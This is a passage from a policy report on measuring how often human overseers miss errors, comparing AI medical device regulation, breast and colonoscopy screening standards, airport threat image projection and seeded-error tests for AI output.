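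The company or researchers running the trial normally propose the margin, and a regulator can reject it. In drug trials, the margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the existing treatment over no treatment, or a useless drug could pass. Within that limit, the choice depends on how much of that benefit patients could reasonably give up for another gain, such as fewer side effects. In screening, the gain might be less work for specialists, as in a trial that used such a margin to test AI for breast cancer screening.

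A margin avoids the need to agree on an absolute miss rate, but it sets a low standard if existing practice is poor. A method compared with the eye specialists who found 33% of retinopathy could pass with a sensitivity of about 30%. Losses can also accumulate if each new method only has to come within five points of the one before. Three replacements could then reduce sensitivity from 85% to nearly 70%.

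### Testing the clinician and the AI together

US regulation already requires manufacturers to test some devices together with their users. For software that helps radiologists assess suspected cancerous lesions, the manufacturer has to show that radiologists perform better with the software than without it, although the regulation sets no minimum improvement. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts also published non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which emphasise the performance of the human and the AI as a team.

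FDA has not finished its broader guidance on AI. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on evaluating usability but is not in force. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Guidance that took effect in August 2026 covers how much evidence about users a manufacturer should submit. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, it needs to submit only a short statement that the change does not affect its assessment of users. But the new algorithm may make different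 errors. It might overlook flat lesions that the old one found, and doctors who had learned to rely on the software might not look for them. FDA staff stressed that the guidance affects only what manufacturers submit, and that manufacturers should still do whatever user testing the device needs.

US law exempts some software from device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) explain in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* that FDA's 2022 guidance limited this exemption to software that offers a list of options, and that the agency has since changed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The exemption does not require evidence of how often clinicians catch bad advice.

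In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they go on sale. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one idea is to require some of them to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Treating a device as less risky because a clinician reviews its output makes sense only if the clinician catches a reasonable share of its errors.

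Healthcare providers are reluctant to take on that role. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. For autonomous retinopathy screening, the manufacturer already accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

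The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error as far as possible. Where the AI Act also applies, its Article 14 requires them to make effective oversight possible. Neither law expressly requires manufacturers to test the clinician and the AI together, or sets a detection rate for the clinician.

Published evidence from clinical practice is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared or approved to registered prospective trials. The search would have missed unpublished studies that manufacturers submitted to FDA, so there may be more tests of devices together with their users.

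### What the device's sensitivity reveals about its overseer

In the IDx-DR trial, 65 of the device's 238 positive results were wrong (27%), as were 25 of its 581 negative results (about 4%). If a doctor had reviewed every result, they would have seen many false alarms but only about one missed case in every 23 negative results. Missed cases are the more harmful error, and their rarity would have made them easier to overlook.

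These figures do not show how many errors the doctor would have caught. Consider two doctors who review the same 198 diseased patients:

| | Device's misses caught | Correct detections overruled | Sensitivity of doctor and device together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device alone | None | None | 87% |
| Careful doctor | 50% | 2% | 92% |
| Careless doctor | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A joint test would distinguish between these doctors, but it could still conceal poor oversight. The clinicians who read knee scans became more accurate with the AI's help, which would satisfy a rule that the device must improve their performance, but they still missed a third of its errors.

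To measure oversight, researchers have to separately analyse the cases the AI got wrong, and a trial designed for the device may contain too few of them. If a doctor had caught 15 of the 25 cases that IDx-DR missed, the doctor's estimated miss rate would be 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

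## Cancer screening: targets for the people who read the images

Breast screening programmes set numerical targets for how well people detect cancer, whereas device regulators avoid setting such targets for human detection. Reading screening images also resembles overseeing AI. A reader searches thousands of mostly normal images for a few cancers, with no alarm to prompt them, much as an overseer looks for occasional errors in the output of a mostly accurate AI.

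### Counting misses years later

The NHS in England invites women aged 50 up to their 71st birthday for a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, every three years. The readers, who are radiologists or specially trained colleagues, decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. A biopsy can soon establish whether a recalled woman has cancer, but when a woman isn't recalled, nobody knows whether the readers were right unless a cancer appears later.

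An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, screening finds cancer in 8 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 of the other 992 develop an interval cancer. If every interval cancer counted as a miss, the miss rate would be 3 out of 11, or 27%. The figure is similar in Germany. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only 70–72% of cancers, even though two people read each image.

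Many interval cancers were not visible at the time of screening, however. Staff therefore go back to the earlier mammogram and compare it with the images taken at diagnosis. Of every 100 interval cancers reviewed in England, 80 had left no sign on the earlier mammogram, 13 had left signs that most readers would not have detected, and 7 had left signs that most readers would have detected. The miss rate depends heavily on which of these count:

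| What counts as a miss | Misses per 1,000 women | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 3 | 27% |
| Only those with some sign on the earlier image | 0.6 | 7% |
| Only those that most readers would have detected | 0.2 | 3% |

The two lower rates are probably too low, because they leave out cancers that a reader missed and the next round of screening found.

Anyone who sets a miss rate for AI oversight faces the same choice about which misses to count. A provider judging residual risk needs the broadest count, because an uncorrected error does the same harm whether or not the overseer could have recognised it. An employer judging an overseer needs something closer to the narrowest count, because it is unfair to blame someone for an error their colleagues would also have missed.

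The narrower counts depend on human judgement. Reviewers know that the woman developed cancer and where it was, which makes faint signs look more obvious than they were. A national survey found that English screening units classify interval cancers differently from one another. Public Health England's leaflet *Interval cancers explained* says that the 7 in 100 are safety incidents for which the woman should receive a formal apology. A unit that reviews its own cases therefore has some reason to call a sign subtle.

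### How a panel chose a minimum of 75%

In the United States, Carney and colleagues (2010) set out to define the lowest acceptable performance for individual mammogram readers. They used the Angoff method, which examiners developed to set pass marks. Judges picture a group of candidates and decide what result separates the barely competent from those who fall short.

A panel of ten expert radiologists worked in two phases. In the first, each expert imagined 100 doctors who read mammograms, then chose a cut-off for each of six measures. The researchers told the experts that a doctor outside the cut-offs would be advised to consider more training. After each round, the group saw the average and range of its answers and could revise them. In the second phase, the researchers showed the experts how real US doctors performed and how many would fall outside each cut-off. The experts then chose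 cut-offs again until they agreed.

| Measure | Acceptable range |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 75% |
| Specificity | 88–95% |
| Women recalled | 5–12% |
| Recalled women who have cancer | 3–8% |
| Recommended biopsies that find cancer | 20–40% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | At least 2.5 |

The panel set both a minimum and a maximum for several measures. A doctor who recalls more than 12% of women probably causes too many false alarms, while one who recalls fewer than 5% may be missing cancers. The panel therefore limited the criterion (how readily a doctor recalls women) as well as the misses. A doctor who just met the minimums for sensitivity and specificity would have a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish women with cancer from those without) of about 1.85.

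Carney and colleagues estimated that 18–28% of US readers would fall short on sensitivity or cancers detected, and 34–49% on the other measures. If training brought all of them into the acceptable range, doctors would find 14 more cancers and cause 880 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women. If five in every 1,000 women have cancer, those 14 are about 3% of all cancers. Bringing the weakest readers up to the minimum would therefore reduce false alarms much more than misses.

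The method produces a number quickly and makes clear who chose it. But nobody calculated 75% from the harm a missed cancer does. The experts belonged to the profession they were judging, and they saw how many colleagues would fail before settling on the final figures. This kept the standard realistic but may also have made it more lenient. The consequence of falling below the figure is also mild, and the panel might have chosen a different one if those doctors had to stop reading mammograms.

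The panel also considered each measure separately, although a doctor who finds more cancers can reasonably recall more women. Diana Miglioretti's group later updated the criteria to judge the measures together. She told AuntMinnie that the purpose was to identify radiologists who "might need additional training" (*Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*).

Such standards are usually based on expert opinion. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, found 20 quality measures in 11 guidelines on breast screening. Only five had support beyond expert opinion in at least one guideline. One of these was the recall rate. Observational studies had identified a recall rate above which further recalls do more harm than good.

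### Minimums and goals in England

England applies its standards to screening services instead of individual readers. Most have an "acceptable" level, which serves as a minimum, and an "achievable" level, which serves as a goal. These are the ones in *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* that bear most directly on detection:

| Measure | Acceptable | Achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, first screen | Below 9% | Below 7% |
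| Women recalled, later screens | Below 4% | Below 3% |
| Recalled women who have cancer, later screens | At least 24% | At least 33% |
| Invasive cancers found, compared with the number expected | At least 1.00 | At least 1.20 |
| Invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women, first year after screening | Below 0.65 | None set |
| Same, second year | Below 1.40 | None set |
| Same, third year | Below 1.65 | None set |

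No standard limits the miss rate directly, but the last three come close by limiting interval cancers. Together they allow almost 3.7 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years. On the broadest count, which treats every interval cancer as a miss, a service that found cancer in 8 women per 1,000 could miss up to 32% of cancers and still meet all three standards.

The expected number of cancers comes from a Swedish screening trial, adjusted for the women's ages and raised by 20% because breast cancer has become more common. This measure is available long before the count of interval cancers, and it ties the minimum to trial results.

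Other thresholds come from what services were already achieving. *Breast screening supporting information* explains that officials based the current recall limits on the spread of results from 2016 to 2019. This lowered the acceptable limit for later screens from 7% to 4%. A limit set this way is feasible, since many services already meet it, but its feasibility does not show that the remaining false alarms are worth tolerating.

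The American panel would accept a US reader who recalled 10% of women, but a service that recalled 10% at later screens would be far outside the English limit. Differences in how often women attend and how many people read each image explain part of this gap, but a threshold from one system would still be a poor guide to what is tolerable in another.

English officials also advise services to look at several measures together. If a very high share of recalled women have cancer, readers may be recalling only the obvious cases and missing small cancers that appear later. In signal detection terms, their criterion may be too strict.

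### What follows a shortfall

Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, a service whose cancer detection falls below the acceptable level should examine its last three years of data and investigate the cause, including each reader's statistics, with advice from the national quality assurance team. A service that misses a minimum does not automatically have to stop screening. Commissioners, who pay for the service, discuss unmet standards with its managers. Inspectors visit services and publish reports, such as NHS England's *Screening Quality Assurance visit report* on Nottingham in May 2025.

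The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026) makes shortfalls easy to see by marking each unit's results green if they reach the achievable level, amber if they reach only the acceptable level, and red if they reach neither.

Readers in England discuss their figures at an annual appraisal. These include their recall rate, the cancers they detected and their "discrepant cancers", which are cancers they missed but a colleague spotted on the same images. Discrepant cancers indicate a reader's misses earlier than interval cancers do, but they cannot include a cancer that both readers overlooked. The national training centres offer individual tuition to radiologists with a specific problem.

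The EU has no binding equivalent. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *European Quality Assurance Scheme for Breast Cancer Services* (2025) describes a voluntary scheme in which independent bodies certify services, from screening to palliative care. Its requirements include one on radiologists' performance and one on reporting screening indicators. The first official version became available in October 2025, according to the Centre's *The official European QA scheme for Breast Cancer Services is available* (2025).

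To be certified, a service must meet all the requirements, according to an earlier brochure from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, although the current scheme offers a time-limited route to meeting them in stages. The requirements are minimums only for certification, since a service can operate without it. England's standards cover every NHS breast screening service, but falling short of them leads mainly to investigation and support.

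### A substitute for misses in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for cancers and adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor overlooked, so professional bodies use the adenoma detection rate, the share of screening examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If two doctors see similar patients and one finds adenomas in 15% of them and the other in 40%, the first is probably missing many.

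Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, tested whether a doctor's adenoma detection rate predicts patients' outcomes. They linked doctors' rates in a large US healthcare organisation to cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination. According to Becker's ASC's *Adenoma detection rate lowering colorectal cancer risk*, the data covered 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors. The doctors' rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%, and their patients later developed 712 cancers. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer, which compounds to about 26% over ten points.

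According to The ASCO Post, moving from the lowest fifth of doctors (below 19%) to the highest (34–53%) could prevent one cancer over the next decade for every 213 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so doctors with high detection rates might have differed in other ways that protected their patients. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* addressed part of this problem by following changes in individual doctors' rates. Patients of doctors whose rates improved had a lower risk of later cancer and death, which makes it more likely that finding adenomas protects patients.

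In 2024, the two main US professional societies in the field raised their recommended minimum adenoma detection rate from 25% to 35%. At least four-fifths of the doctors in the study by Corley and colleagues had rates below 35%. Corley said in Kaiser Permanente's *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* that rates varied widely even among doctors who met national standards, so a doctor who meets a minimum can still have much room to improve.

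Adenomas are common, so the detection rate is quick to measure. After 200 examinations, a doctor who finds adenomas in 35% of patients will have found them in about 70 people, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points. A typical US mammogram reader would need about 16,000 examinations to find 70 cancers.

The measure counts a patient with one adenoma the same as a patient with five, so a doctor could stop looking carefully after finding the first without lowering their score. It also does not count false alarms, such as harmless growths that the doctor removes.

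For AI oversight, the equivalent would be the share of outputs in which each overseer finds a real error. An organisation could use this rate to compare overseers who check similar work, even if it didn't know the total number of errors. But it would first have to show, as Corley and colleagues did, that overseers with higher rates miss fewer harmful errors. The measure would also become less useful as the AI improved, because errors would be too rare to compare overseers quickly.

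### Testing people and AI as one unit

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the Swedish MASAI trial, which measured misses when radiologists worked with AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's help in detecting cancers.

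According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group had only one reader, and the number of readings fell by 44%. This reduction was a reason to accept a non-inferiority margin, which the researchers set at 20%. The trial therefore had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
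| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group therefore passed narrowly, and the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, also describes the reduction as non-significant.

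The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Specificity did not fall, so the gain did not come from simply recalling more healthy women. The radiologists and AI together were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, with a d′ of about 3.0 compared with 2.8.

However, more of this increase came from extra cancers found at screening than from the drop in interval cancers. The position paper gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the measured sensitivity without helping the women. According to the position paper, this is probably not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

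Randomisation should give the two groups about the same number of interval cancers that nobody could have seen on the earlier image, so the researchers can compare the totals without judging which cancers were visible. But including the cancers nobody could have seen makes the margin looser than it looks. Suppose that, as in England, only 20% of interval cancers had left some sign on the earlier image, or about 0.35 per 1,000 women in the control group. The margin, a 20% increase in all interval cancers, is also about 0.35 per 1,000, so the number of visible cancers that readers missed could have doubled before the total reached it.

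The trial tested the arrangement that patients would encounter, which matters most for deciding whether to use it. Like other joint tests, it did not measure how well the radiologists oversaw the AI. To measure that, the researchers would have to take the cancers that the AI scored as low risk and count how many the radiologists recalled anyway.

The result also comes from a particular combination of software, staff and patients. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier paper from the trial, lists four screening sites, all in southwest Sweden.

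### Small numbers, incentives and delay

Individual readers see too few cancers for their miss rates to be reliable. US readers need to interpret only 480 mammograms a year. Miglioretti told AuntMinnie that these may include just two cancers. With two cancers, a reader's sensitivity for the year can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A good reader who detects 85% of cancers in the long run would miss at least one of the two in 28% of years, and so fall below the panel's minimum of 75%. A poor reader who detects 60% would catch both in 36% of years and score 100%.

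Specialists elsewhere may read up to 5,000 mammograms a year. At five cancers per 1,000, they would see 75 cancers in three years. If such a reader found 64 of them (85%), their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 76% to 92%. Even three years at a very high caseload would only just show that the reader was above the minimum.

*Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* proposes allowing for this uncertainty by counting readers as adequate only if their whole confidence interval is on the right side of a benchmark. For cancers detected, the benchmark is 2.4 per 1,000 mammograms, a rate that 90% of US readers exceed. A reader with the median rate of 4.4 would need about 3,200 mammograms to pass, which takes almost seven years at 480 a year. Before then, the rule can't distinguish a reader who is inadequate from one who has too little data.

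England reduces the problem by judging services and combining several years of results. Even so, a service screening 15,000 women a year and exactly at the limit for first-year interval cancers would expect about 10, and chance alone could produce from 4 to 16. The count also depends on how common cancer is in the local population, so a high count does not prove that the readers are at fault.

Pooling results can hide a weak reader. If one of five readers missed twice as many cancers as the others, the service's overall miss rate would be only 20% higher than if that reader matched the others. England therefore still needs the individual data from appraisals to identify readers who need help.

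Readers who know their misses are being counted may recall more women to protect themselves. A limit on recalls restrains this, but it can also lead readers to dismiss a doubtful image to stay under the limit. It is uncertain how strongly readers respond to either pressure. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, note that the effect of target recall rates on cancer detection is unclear, especially when readers have to keep to a set rate. England uses the figures for investigation and training, which probably gives readers less reason to protect their scores than an automatic penalty would.

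The delay is harder to fix. With three years between screens, the full count of interval cancers for mammograms taken in January 2027 cannot be ready before January 2030. If a service combines three years of mammograms, the oldest will be about six years old when the count is complete. MASAI published its interval cancer results in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. An AI developer may replace its model several times while a service waits for its results.

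## Airport security: measuring misses with inserted threats

An airport may never learn of its misses, whereas breast screening programmes discover many of theirs years later. If a passenger carries a forgotten knife through the checkpoint and flies home without using it, nobody learns that the screener overlooked it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could wait decades and still be unable to measure how often screeners miss them. Airports therefore insert threats themselves, either as false images on the screener's monitor or as objects that testers try to smuggle through.

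### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners know that this happens, but not when. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without the inserted image; otherwise, someone inspects the bag. When a screener lets an inserted threat through, the software records a miss and displays a message saying so.

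Airports typically add false threats to 1–4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The European airport they studied used 2.9%. Its two image libraries each held about 1,000 images, showing roughly 250 objects from four angles.

The airport's software measured misses but not false alarms, so a high score could mean that a screener was skilled or merely quick to flag bags. The software counted the bags that screeners rejected when no inserted threat was present, but many of these were not false alarms because they contained liquids or laptops that the passenger should have taken out. Some systems for checked baggage show complete stored images of bags instead of adding a threat to an image of a real one. They can also measure false alarms, because the stored images can include bags known to be harmless.

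### Thresholds, training and removal from duty

EU rules prescribe extra training for a screener whose TIP score falls below a threshold. Buser and colleagues add that screeners often have to pass recertification before resuming work, and that some airports reward or penalise them according to their scores. The European Commission (2015) set out the public rules on aviation security in Regulation 2015/1998, which refers to a separate, unpublished decision for detailed measures.

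The Regulation discloses more about working conditions. CASRA, a Swiss research centre, quotes the Regulation's rule that screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then take a break of at least ten minutes (CASRA, 2018). The AI Act sets no such limit for overseers.

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or supervises the checkpoints. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes several tests with different consequences:

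| Test | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|
| False images, reviewed monthly | Remedial training for anyone below a target percentage |
| Undercover test | No return to that screening task until the screener completes remedial training |
| Annual proficiency review | Possible removal from the job after two or three failed attempts |

The target percentage for false images is secret, and the government classifies the detection rates from undercover tests. The secrecy is understandable, since an attacker could use the figures to choose a method or an airport, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the tolerated miss rate is reasonable. AI regulators can borrow the method from airport security, but they have no public figure to adopt. They would also have less reason for secrecy in fields such as medicine, where nobody is trying to get an error past the doctor.

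### How many images a fair score takes

TIP images vary a lot in difficulty, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the individual, psychologists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

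| Reliability | Images needed, first six months | Screeners who saw too few | Images needed, last six months | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

As the average detection rate climbed to around 90%, the scores became less reliable because most screeners' scores were too similar to distinguish between them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned the images, since the airport had to replace only a small part of each library every year. The data cannot separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%. France's list of approved image libraries, STAC's *Bibliothèque d’images fictives ou d’images de menaces (TIP)* (2026), gives expiry dates at the end of the year.

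Reliability shows how well a test ranks people. A rule with a minimum score also requires each person's score to be precise, which is hard to achieve in a month. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 false threats in six months, or about 58 a month. If US screeners see a similar number, one who detects 85% in the long run could score from about 76% to 94% in any one month by chance.

### Why rare targets are easier to miss

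People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different people and tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 banned items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. People can therefore easily miss a rare type of threat even if threats in general are fairly common.

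Professional experience does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test where it was common. Trained TSA officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

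The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they flag something. They may also stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a less worrying possibility, that people get used to answering "no" and sometimes press the button too quickly. Becker and colleagues report that a forced delay did not eliminate the effect, which suggests that hasty answers are not the whole explanation. Filming the searchers did not eliminate it either, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

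An overseer will therefore miss a smaller share of errors in a test full of them than at work. Suppose someone misses 10% of errors in a test where half the outputs are wrong. If their skill stayed the same at work but their criterion shifted as much as the mammogram readers' results imply, they would miss about 26%. The size of the shift will differ between tasks, but a regulator that wants a 10% miss rate at work can't rely on a test with that many errors.

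Inserted targets can also reduce the miss rate they are used to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Half the students also saw 50 extra images mixed in, each with a known T and feedback, and they became better at finding the real targets. But the benefit depended on the inserted targets resembling the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and when every inserted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently inserted target, which may explain this result.

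It is less clear whether this works in practice. The students' task was so easy that they rarely raised false alarms, so the experiments could not properly distinguish better skill from a greater willingness to report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both false alarms and detections. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

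An organisation that inserts errors should probably keep doing so. A score measured during continuous insertion applies to an overseer who regularly sees errors, and that overseer might miss more if the insertions stopped. Even with continuous insertion, the score is weak evidence of how well the overseer catches types of error that nobody inserts.

### What undercover tests find

In an undercover test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a fake bomb or a weapon through the checkpoint. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report, said that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 such tests, according to officials briefed on the results. Roth, the inspector general responsible for the tests, testified that the official results are secret. Two years later, Kerley and Cook asked a source whether the failure rate in a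 new round was 80%, and the source replied that they were "in the ballpark" (*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, 2017).

The 96% failure rate is not a miss rate for people reading X-ray images, because investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error (Washington Times, 2015). In one of the 70 tests, a metal detector sounded an alarm, but the screeners who patted the tester down failed to find the fake bomb taped to his back. The testers also knew TSA's procedures in detail, and a former head of the agency called them "super terrorists". Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they do not show how often screeners miss an ordinary threat.

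The European airport's undercover tests gave a very different result. Buser and colleagues examined almost 1,200 tests in which objects were hidden in X-rayed bags, and screeners found 79% of them. Based on their statistical model, a screener who found 90% of the easiest objects would find only about 52% of the hardest. The choice of test items can therefore determine much of the miss rate.

Screeners with higher TIP scores also did better in the undercover tests. A score one standard deviation above average corresponds to finding about 85% of the hidden objects, compared with 79% for an average score. But TIP scores were higher overall than undercover results, probably because some false images are too easy to spot. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners considered about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. TIP can show which screeners are better and whether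 screeners are improving, but a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

Undercover tests can also overstate how well people perform if the tests stop being secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by TSA's staff at each airport with the same tests run by teams from headquarters. Screeners detected more threats at checkpoints when local staff ran the tests. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during testing. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognised the test bag because the testers always used the same one.

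TSA sensibly guarded against this by requiring the two sets of results to be within a certain number of percentage points of each other. A hospital or bank could do something similar by regularly running its own tests of overseers and having outsiders repeat some of them. However, weaknesses found by testing can still go unfixed. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA's inspection office submitted nine security vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them, and GAO found that the process had not formally resolved any.

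### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose an overseer with a true miss rate of m faces n seeded errors. If the overseer has the same chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the probability of catching all of them is (1 − m)^n. A test with a 95% confidence level should give someone whose miss rate is exactly at the limit no more than a 5% chance of passing. If the test allows no misses, this means:

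(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m)

For a limit of 10%, the formula gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 errors. The number needed is about three divided by the limit.

If the test allows one miss, a poor overseer has an additional way to pass, and the condition becomes:

(1 − m)^n + nm(1 − m)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The test then needs about 60% more errors. The last column of this table shows how often a good overseer, who misses only 2% of errors, would pass the test for a 10% limit:

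| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% | Good overseer passes the 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 | 56% |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 | 77% |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 | 88% |

A test that allows no misses is the shortest, but almost half of the overseers whose true miss rate is one-fifth of the limit would fail it. Allowing retakes weakens the test. Someone with a true miss rate of 10% has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-error test once, but a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

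The length of the test also depends on how rare the errors are. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a test with 29 errors needs 1,000 outputs, and one with 299 errors needs about 10,300. An overseer who checks 100 outputs a day would take more than 100 working days to finish the longer test. An organisation could finish sooner by spreading the errors across 30 overseers, but this would measure only their average miss rate.

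The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors represent the real ones. Testing a doctor on 29 wrong drug doses doesn't measure whether they would notice that the AI had mixed up two patients. To check for false alarms, the test also needs outputs known to be correct and a limit on how many of them the overseer may override. Correct outputs are plentiful, so once someone has verified them, the false-alarm check adds little to the length of the test.

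### Seeding errors in an AI system's output

The most realistic seeded errors are probably mistakes the AI has already made. An organisation could collect outputs that reviewers have confirmed to be wrong and present them again, in proportion to how often each type occurs and how much harm it does. This collection would leave out errors that nobody has noticed, so testers should also audit accepted outputs to look for them. The collection would also need updating whenever the developer updates the model, because old errors may disappear and new ones may appear.

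Testers could also alter a correct output, such as by moving a decimal point in a dose. This is quicker, but it can create the same problem as an unrealistic X-ray image. A false sentence that a tester inserts into a language model's summary may stand out because of its style or because it contradicts the next paragraph, while the model's own errors are often consistent with the text around them. Overseers might also recognise repeated cases, notice that tests always arrive on Monday mornings, or hear about them from colleagues. Testers can check for these problems by asking a few overseers to guess which outputs are tests. If they do much better than chance, the measured miss rate is probably too low.

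Seeding errors is safer at an airport than in a hospital in one respect. A screener who misses a fake bomb image endangers nobody, but a doctor who approves a deliberately wrong dose could harm a patient. This is why AESIA restricts its "forced error" mode to test environments, even though these lack the pressure of ordinary work.

Live testing would need software that blocks every seeded error after the overseer's decision and then presents the correct output for review. Suppose a hospital seeds 300 wrong doses a year, doctors miss 30% of them, and the block fails once in 1,000 times. About 0.09 wrong doses a year would get through, or one every 11 years. The hospital would have to weigh that risk against the errors that better oversight prevents, and it might reasonably refuse to seed potentially fatal doses.

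Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false image. A doctor who has just caught a seeded error might likewise approve the AI's real proposal too readily in the second review.

Fictitious cases avoid both problems because no real patient is waiting for the result. They suit tasks in which the overseer sees only a file, such as reading scans or reviewing loan applications. They work less well when the overseer can investigate further, since a doctor who tries to visit the patient will learn that the case is fictitious.

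## Face recognition: the rule that two people must confirm a match

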